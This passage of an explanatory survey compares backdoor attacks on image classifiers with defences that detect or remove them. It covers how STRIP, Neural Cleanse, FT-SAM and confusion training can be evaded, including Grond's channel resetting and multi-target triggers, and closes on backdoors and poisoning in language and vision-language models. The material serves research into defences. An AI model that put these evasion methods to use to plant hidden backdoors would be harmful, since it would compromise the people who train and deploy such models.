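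Suppose a trigger gives "ship" a lead of 14 over "cat", and "cat" leads "ship" by 6 in the photograph that the defender adds. "Ship" then leads by (14 − 6)/2 = 4 in the mixture, so the label stays the same. Without mixing, an image with a lead of only 4 would also look like a confident classification, since softmax turns leads of 4 and 14 into 98% and almost 100%. Mixing that image with the same photograph would give "ship" a lead of (4 − 6)/2 = −1, which changes the label to "cat".

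If the trigger had given "ship" a lead of only 4, the mixture would have changed the label, as it did for the clean photograph. An ambiguous-region attack could therefore escape detection if the victim network placed triggered inputs just inside the target class, but the trigger would then also be easy to disrupt by accident. STRIP's mixing might also weaken a faint trigger. If it mixes two images equally, a pattern's blending weight drops from 0.2 to 0.1. ShadowPrint was much less successful when the attacker used a weight of 0.1 throughout, although a network trained with the stronger pattern might respond differently to a weakened copy.

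Wang, Mei and colleagues also note that STRIP fails when the trigger lies near the centre of the image or overlaps the main object. Eminence's pattern covers the whole image, so blending in another photograph is likely to interfere with it. The effect of SCALE-UP is harder to predict. Multiplying pixel values by five strengthens a faint pattern in dark areas but erases it in bright areas, because every value above 51 reaches the maximum of 255.

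In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested the two scaling methods against BadNets on CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 5%. Both methods detect triggered inputs but don't repair the model, so the researchers combined each with a procedure that makes the network unlearn the backdoor. The combination reduced the attack success rate from 97.4% to 12.1% with SCALE-UP and to 0.6% with IBD-PSC.

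Clean inputs can also have stable predictions. A photograph with one very distinctive feature may keep its label through many disturbances, for the same reason that a distinctive class can have a large margin in MM-BD. The defender has to set the threshold using clean inputs, and one threshold may not suit every class.

### The path through the layers

Topological evolution dynamics (TED), a method from 2024, examines how an input reaches its final label. At each layer, the defender ranks clean images by how close their features are to the input's, then records the rank of the nearest image from the class that the model finally predicts. An ordinary cat image might produce the ranks 3, 1, 1 and 1 across four layers. A dog image with a trigger that makes the model label it "cat" might produce 60, 45, 20 and 1, because it still resembles other dogs in the earlier layers. The defender learns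 the usual sequences from clean images and flags inputs that depart from them.

TED doesn't depend on the size of the trigger or on the final margin. It assumes that triggered and clean inputs take different paths through the network to the same label. Eminence optimises only the features just before the head, so its loss doesn't make a triggered dog resemble cats in earlier layers. The triggered image's position in a sparse area could even make detection easier, because the nearest clean image of the target class might still have a high rank at the last layer. But an ambiguous clean image could follow a similar path. A dog that resembles a cat may have mostly dogs as neighbours in one layer and mostly cats in the next, so some false alarms are likely near natural boundaries.

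### Triggers with many target classes

Many of these defences look for one class that differs from the rest. An attacker can weaken that contrast by planting a separate trigger for each of several target classes, which gives each one its own small patch. Suppose the patches for five targets in a ten-class model cover 14, 16, 17, 18 and 20 pixels, and those for the other classes cover 60, 62, 64, 66 and 70. The median is 40, and the scaled median distance from it is 34.8. Even the smallest patch has an anomaly index of only 0.75, so Neural Cleanse flags none of the classes.

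In tests by Wang, Yao and colleagues, this happened on traffic signs once more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors. The search still reconstructed the right trigger for every target class. When all 43 classes had backdoors, training the model to ignore the reconstructed triggers reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

Using one trigger for several targets is a harder problem for the defender. In an all-to-X attack, the trigger sends an image to one of X target classes depending on its true class. It might turn every cat and dog into a lorry and every ship into a bird. Wang, Tian and colleagues tested such attacks on CIFAR-10 with a white square as the trigger and a poison rate of 5%. The table shows the attack success rates, in percent, after each defence:

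| Target classes | No defence | Neural Cleanse | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 46.6 | 5.9 | 79.3 |
| 5 | 87.6 | 86.0 | 53.9 | 43.0 | 71.5 |
| 10 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 73.3 | 72.5 | 5.8 |

Neural Cleanse stops working once there are two target classes because the white square no longer makes the model assign all images to the same class. A defender could search for a trigger separately for each pair of source and target classes, as Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest for triggers that affect only some classes. If each of ten classes has a different target, only 10 of the 90 pairs would have an injected shortcut, and those might stand out. The test would take longer, and pairs of classes that are naturally close could still cause false alarms.

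The scaling methods probably fail for another reason, which is that the label now depends on both the trigger and the features of the original image, so a disturbance that damages either can change it. The results also vary widely between runs. With five target classes, the success rate after IBD-PSC had a standard deviation of 35.6 points, so the defence probably worked in some runs and failed in others. Fine-pruning doesn't fit the pattern, since it worked well with one target class and with ten but poorly in between.

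A backdoor with several target classes is harder to learn. At a poison rate of 0.2%, an attack with one target succeeded 87.8% of the time, compared with 50.7% for five targets and 43.8% for ten. Wang, Tian and colleagues used a surrogate model to calculate the average feature vector of each class, grouped similar classes, and assigned each group a target class as far away as possible. This raised success rates by an average of 6.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 16.4 on CIFAR-100 and 14.1 on Tiny ImageNet.

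They choose distant targets, which is the opposite of boundary sampling. They reason that when the source and target classes have similar features, those features interfere with learning the backdoor. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that boundary samples weaken the attack when no defence is used.

Combining several targets with Eminence would also be difficult. An all-to-X attack works only if a triggered cat and a triggered ship remain different enough for the head to give them different labels. Eminence is designed to give them the same feature vector, and the more similar their vectors are in the victim model, the less information the head has for telling them apart.

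## How well these attacks withstand detection and removal in tests

Feng and colleagues tested Eminence against six defences. Beatrix, IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP are meant to detect triggered inputs as they arrive, and Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), neural attention distillation (NAD) and FT-SAM to remove the backdoor. Only SCALE-UP had much effect. The tests presumably used the paper's default setting, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with five poisoned images. They report the results in charts with a short commentary, so the values are approximate.

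### Detecting triggered inputs

For each class, Beatrix learns the usual products of pairs of features, arranged in a table called a Gram matrix, and flags inputs whose products are unusual. Suppose clean cat images always give two features the values 4 and 1, or 1 and 4, so the product is always 4. A triggered image that gives both features a value of 4 looks normal on each feature separately, but its product is 16.

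Beatrix and IBD-PSC typically flagged less than 10% of triggered inputs (their recall). Their F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flagged inputs that contain the trigger, were often near zero.

The Beatrix result is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the attack. If triggered inputs lay in a sparse region of the victim's feature space, their features should be unusual for the target class, and Beatrix should flag many of them. Perhaps training moved them out of the ambiguous region by giving them features like those of ordinary members of the class. Beatrix's threshold may also have been too lenient. IBD-PSC flags inputs whose predictions stay confident when the network's parameters are changed, so its low recall suggests that the triggered inputs did not have exceptionally large margins. Measuring the features and margins of triggered inputs in the victim would help to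 test these interpretations.

SCALE-UP detected more of the triggered inputs. Feng and colleagues attribute this to SCALE-UP's aggressive design and say that it becomes less effective at the much lower poison rates of realistic settings. But SCALE-UP examines incoming images, not the training data, so the poison rate can matter only by changing how strongly the model responds to the trigger. The default poison rate in these experiments was also already 0.01%.

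A detector that catches most triggered inputs can still be impractical if it also flags many clean ones. Suppose it catches 80% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones. In a test where half the inputs contain the trigger, 80% of the flagged inputs are triggered and the F1 score is 80%. If only one input in 1,000 contains the trigger, 0.4% of the flagged inputs are triggered and the F1 score drops to 0.8%. The difference comes from how often the attacker uses the trigger after deployment, not from the poison rate in training. To judge SCALE-UP, a defender would need its false-positive rate, which Feng and colleagues do not state.

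SCALE-UP may have done better because it multiplies the pixel values, which can strengthen a faint pattern like Eminence's, while IBD-PSC leaves the pattern unchanged.

### Removing the backdoor

After each of the three removal methods, Eminence still succeeded more than 85% of the time.

ABL makes the network unlearn the training examples with the lowest loss, because networks usually learn a backdoor faster than they learn ordinary classes. If only five images were poisoned and ABL isolated 1% of CIFAR-10, at least 495 of the 500 isolated images would be clean. Unlearning them could damage the classifier without removing the backdoor, which would explain why clean accuracy apparently fell under ABL but stayed high under NAD and FT-SAM.

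NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean data and uses it as a teacher. It then trains the original network to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in an image the intermediate layers respond most strongly. If the backdoor survives fine-tuning in the teacher, it may also survive in the original network.

FT-SAM also fine-tunes on clean data, but it looks for weights w that keep the loss L low even after the worst small change ε:

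min over w of [max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)]

Here ρ limits the size of the change. The method relies on an observed link between backdoors and neurons with unusually large weights. This kind of training tends to shrink those weights.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) tested FT-SAM against twelve earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, and none succeeded more than 24% of the time afterwards. Eminence's result is therefore remarkable for an attacker who can only add data. Its five images may leave a weaker trace in the weights than the thousands used in most of those tests, and FT-SAM may also have run with gentler settings. Feng and colleagues report no result for BadNets or any other attack under the same three defences, so it is hard to tell whether the defences were working properly.

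The lack of a comparison with an unpoisoned network also matters here, because a perfect repair would make the poisoned network behave like one. If the optimised pattern already caused an unpoisoned network to assign many images to the target class, the attack would appear to survive a repair that had removed every effect of the poisoning.

### What the Eminence tests leave out

Feng and colleagues describe Neural Cleanse, STRIP and I-BAU in their review of defences but report no tests of them. I-BAU finds perturbations that mislead the model and trains it to resist them, so it might work well against a universal pattern. Their threat model allows the victim to search the feature space for clusters and outliers, but they do not run such a search in their experiments. They also do not test any defence that measures distance to a decision boundary, inspects a whole model for a backdoor, or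 prunes neurons, and the appendices contain only proofs.

None of the tests involves a defender who knows how the attack works. Such a defender could optimise their own gathering pattern on the trained model, blend it into clean images, and check whether the model gives nearly all of them the same label with high confidence. They would have to compare the result with unpoisoned models, because any network may assign a tight cluster to a single class. This check would fail if the defender's pattern gathered features in a different place from the attacker's.

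Whether an attack appears to resist removal depends heavily on which defences are tested. Feng and colleagues list WaNet, the image-warping attack, as resistant to model repair in a summary table. But when Xu and Koffas tested it on CIFAR-10 against four pruning methods and five fine-tuning methods, its success rate was at most 5% after each one.

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of Eminence or a defence tested against it. ShadowPrint, the closest related attack, comes from some of the same researchers. Feng and colleagues have released their code, so others can repeat the experiments. Recent defences may address a different problem. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, addresses backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the model, whereas Eminence's backdoor works as soon as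 training ends.

### Grond: spreading a backdoor across the weights

Xu and Koffas argue that attackers have focused on hiding triggers in images and features while leaving obvious traces in the model's parameters. They measured how much adding the trigger to an image changes each channel (one of the feature maps that a convolutional layer produces). In earlier attacks, a few channels changed far more than the rest. Setting the weights of those channels to zero removed the backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy in all ten attacks they tested this way. A real defender could not do this directly, because the measurement requires the trigger.

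Their own attack, Grond, is designed to avoid such channels. The attacker optimises a faint pattern that pushes images towards the target class on a surrogate model, adds it to some target-class images and leaves their labels unchanged. She also controls the victim's training. After each pass through the data, she calculates a sensitivity σₖ for every channel k in a layer, which is an upper limit on how much the channel can amplify a change in its input. She then replaces a channel's weights with the layer's average weights if

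σₖ > mean(σ) + u · std(σ)

where u is a fixed threshold. Suppose nine channels have a sensitivity of 1 and one has a sensitivity of 5. The mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 1.2, so with u = 2 the limit is 3.8 and the attacker resets the last channel. If all ten had a sensitivity of 1.4, none would exceed the limit. The network can keep the backdoor only by spreading it across many channels, which makes it harder to prune without damaging the classifier.

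The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for selected attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poison rate:

| Attack | No defence | Average after four pruning methods | Average after five fine-tuning methods | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 33.9 | 29.8 | 2.8 |
| Blend | 100 | 39.7 | 62.0 | 1.7 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 99.7 | 66.1 | 33.3 | 22.4 |
| Narcissus | 99.6 | 84.5 | 64.2 | 24.0 |
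| Grond | 98.0 | 91.7 | 93.4 | 80.1 |

The averages don't show how widely results varied among the five fine-tuning methods, which include FT-SAM. The Blend attack, for example, succeeded almost every time after three of these methods but less than 10% of the time after the other two.

In an ablation test on InceptionNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, Grond's optimised trigger needed the resetting step to survive FT-SAM. After FT-SAM, the trigger succeeded 92.0% of the time when the attacker had used the step, but only 2.4% of the time when the attacker had skipped it.

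That makes Eminence's resistance to the same method harder to explain. An Eminence attacker does not control training, so she cannot reset channels. Feng and colleagues say their attack survives because it changes the arrangement of features instead of adding an easily removable artefact, but they do not measure its effect on individual channels. Perhaps the victim needs to change little because the trigger has already gathered the images together. Measuring channel sensitivity before and after poisoning would test this.

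Grond also did well against detectors that inspect a finished model. Neural Cleanse flagged 5 of 20 Grond models with a 5% poison rate and 1 of 20 with a 0.5% rate. FeatureRE flagged none. Xu and Koffas suggest that FeatureRE depends too much on separation between clean and triggered features, which is weak in Grond.

### Ten attacks measured in three spaces

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured the "footprints" that backdoors leave, meaning differences in images, features and parameters. They did this instead of testing attacks against defences, which shows only whether those defences work. They compared ten attacks, not including Eminence, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. All ten attacks ran on ResNet-18, and some also ran on VGG-16 and a small vision transformer. Xu and Picek, two of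 the researchers behind Grond, also worked on this study.

The image tests used ten measures of how much the trigger changes a picture, ranging from the largest change in any pixel to estimates of how different the picture looks to a person.

For features, one of their main measures is the silhouette score. For each example, let a be its average distance from others in its own group, clean or poisoned, and b its average distance from the other group. Its score is

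(b − a) / max(a, b)

An example with a = 1 and b = 4 scores 0.75, while complete overlap gives a score near zero. The score can mislead when poisoned images split into subgroups by their original class, as WaNet's do. Each subgroup may overlap with the target class even though the poisoned images as a whole do not form a compact group. Tajalli and colleagues therefore added a class-by-class measure. For each source class, it adds the average spread of the clean target images to that of the poisoned images, then divides the sum by the distance between the two group means. The final value is the average over source classes, and higher values mean more overlap. Both measures use a two-dimensional map of the features, and the results can change with how the map is made.

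For parameters, they used the same two measures as Xu and Koffas: a channel's response to the trigger and its sensitivity. A channel can be very sensitive without playing any part in the backdoor, so they also combined the measures. They divided the channel's response to the trigger by the same channel's response in a clean model, then multiplied the result by its sensitivity. For example, if a channel's response is 6 in the backdoored model and 2 in the clean one, and its sensitivity is 4, the combined measure is (6 ÷ 2) × 4 = 12.

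The next table gives the average footprint of each attack. Tajalli and colleagues ranked the results within each dataset on a scale from 0, the smallest footprint, to 1, the largest:

| Attack | Images | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
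| Adaptive-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack slightly reduces the number of colour levels in an image, DFST changes the image's style, and DFBA edits a trained model directly. No family of attacks is inconspicuous in all three of the input, feature and parameter spaces. BppAttack barely changes the image but leaves large traces in the network. Grond leaves the smallest traces in the parameters and comes closest to being inconspicuous in all three spaces.

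On average, the rank correlation between measures of the same space was 0.50 higher than between measures of different spaces (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.62). The evidence for a direct trade-off between hiding a trigger in the image and hiding it in the parameters is weaker. The correlation between those two groups of measures was −0.24, with an interval of −0.41 to 0.07, which includes zero.

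Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. A small footprint in one space helped an attack mainly against defences that examine that space. This is a reason for caution about Eminence, which Feng and colleagues tested against only a few kinds of defence. Eminence blends a pattern into the whole image, as Blend does, so with a similar blending weight its footprint in the image could be moderately large. Its footprints in the features and parameters are unknown.

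These measurements are meant for researchers who already know about the attack. Only channel sensitivity can be computed from the model's weights alone. Most of the others require the trigger or a list of the poisoned images, which a defender does not have.

### A failed attack also looks inconspicuous

Adaptive-Patch had the smallest footprint in the features, but it often failed. Its success rates on ResNet-18, in percent, varied widely between datasets:

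| Poison rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 92.2 | 2.98 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 5% | 30.1 | 66.7 | 41.6 | 20.2 |

On CIFAR-10, poisoning more of the training data made the attack much weaker. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, however, its success rate never fell below 71.5% across 15 runs with three target classes, and its silhouette score was always lower than those of 28 comparison models with other backdoors. The attack seems to work reliably in the setting where its designers developed it but poorly elsewhere.

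A failed backdoor leaves few traces because the network has not learned it, so it can look well hidden if its success rate is left out. At a 0.3% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100, Adaptive-Patch succeeded only 2.98% of the time. It had a silhouette score of 0.058, compared with 0.462 for BadNets, and the smallest channel response to the trigger of any attack on that dataset. Adaptive-Blend at a 5% poisoning rate had an even lower silhouette score, 0.038, but succeeded 90.6% of the time, so it did hide its poisoned images from that measure.

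Tajalli and colleagues repeated the comparison after excluding the 15 of 76 results in which the attack succeeded less than 60% of the time. BppAttack still had the smallest footprint in the images, Adaptive-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters. Raising the cutoff to 80% left only one result each for Adaptive-Patch and Grond, but further runs on CIFAR-10 support the same ranking on most measures.

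### Finding five images among 50,000

Eminence poisons only five images, so a training-data filter could catch all of them and still remove mostly clean images. At a 1% false-positive rate, it would remove about 100 clean images for each poisoned one. For half of the removed images to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, or five clean images in the whole dataset.

For a defender who discards flagged images automatically, missing some poisoned images may matter more than these false alarms. If a filter has a 90% chance of catching each poisoned image, independently of the others, it catches all five only 59% of the time. But Eminence's poisoned images may have such similar features that a filter would catch them all or miss them all. Feng and colleagues do not report how well the attack works with only one or two images, so the effect of missing a few is unknown.

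Xu and Koffas give real counts for a filter called confusion training at somewhat higher poison rates. The defender trains a model on the suspect data together with batches of clean images that have random labels. The random labels disrupt the link between ordinary features and classes but not the link between the trigger and the target class, so images that the model still labels correctly are suspect. With 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.3%, it gave these results:

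| Attack | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flagged images that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 150 of 150 | 222 | 40% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 86 of 150 | 3,825 | 2.2% |
| Grond | 29 of 150 | 6,349 | 0.5% |

Grond escaped confusion training largely because its trigger uses ordinary features of the target class, and the random labels disrupted those features too. But at a 5% poison rate, the filter caught 2,499 of Grond's 2,500 poisoned images. Eminence's trigger does not deliberately copy features of the target class, so confusion training might treat it more like BadNets. Even with BadNets' false-positive rate of about 0.45%, however, the filter would flag 45 clean images for each of Eminence's five poisoned ones.

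### Larger images, other data and language models

Most tests of ambiguous-region attacks use very small photographs. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and Tiny ImageNet images, the largest that Feng and colleagues used, are 64. Tests of boundary sampling by He and colleagues also included ImageNet-1k, but there is no comparable test of Eminence.

Results for other attacks suggest that neither success nor resistance to removal carries over reliably from one dataset to another. In tests by Tajalli and colleagues at a 0.3% poison rate, Narcissus succeeded 98.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 13.6% on Imagenette, and Grond's success rate fell from 76.6% to 1.8%. Imagenette's images were larger, at 80 pixels wide, but the dataset also has far fewer training images, so image size may not be the cause of the drop.

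Defences can be less effective on larger datasets. After the FT-SAM defence, the Narcissus attack succeeded 24.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 83.4% of the time on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Xu and Koffas used a different network for the ImageNet tests, so the difference has several possible causes. The network alone can have a large effect. On CIFAR-10, WaNet's success rate was 98.5% with ResNet-18 but 22.1% with the small vision transformer. Eminence did well on transformers when no defence was used, but Feng and colleagues do not report separate defence results for transformers.

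The closest recent tests outside image classification involve models that handle both images and text. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares ways to filter poisoned image–text pairs. Its most consistent signal, a measure of disagreement between neighbouring examples, caught 90% of the poison from the Shadowcast attack and 75% from MP-Nav, while wrongly flagging 5% of clean examples. *TraceGuard* also finds that a single poisoned pair can resemble clean data, but a successful attack needs several pairs that push the model towards the same behaviour. A defender can look for that shared influence, although five poisoned examples provide much less evidence of it than several hundred.

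*EntropyScan* (2026) tests a detector for vision-language models against Shadowcast at poison rates from 0.14% to 5.71%. The attack became more successful as the poison rate rose, and detection worked best when the attack was highly successful. Testing the detector on Eminence would show whether this pattern holds for a strong attack that uses very little poison, since Eminence's poison rate is 14 times lower than the lowest rate tested here.

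Eminence does not transfer directly to language models. It blends a faint pattern into every pixel of an image, but text consists of separate words or word fragments, so an attacker could not add 20% of a pattern to a sentence. She might search for a phrase that gathers the features of many sentences, but that would be a different optimisation problem. Boundary sampling would be easier to adapt, because a text classifier with a linear head has decision boundaries like those of an image classifier.

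Defence results for language models may also depend on whether the attacker mislabels the poisoned examples. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) examined the internal features of several language models and found that dirty-label and clean-label attacks encode their backdoors in systematically different ways. A defence that works against a dirty-label attack could therefore miss its clean-label version, even if both use the same trigger.
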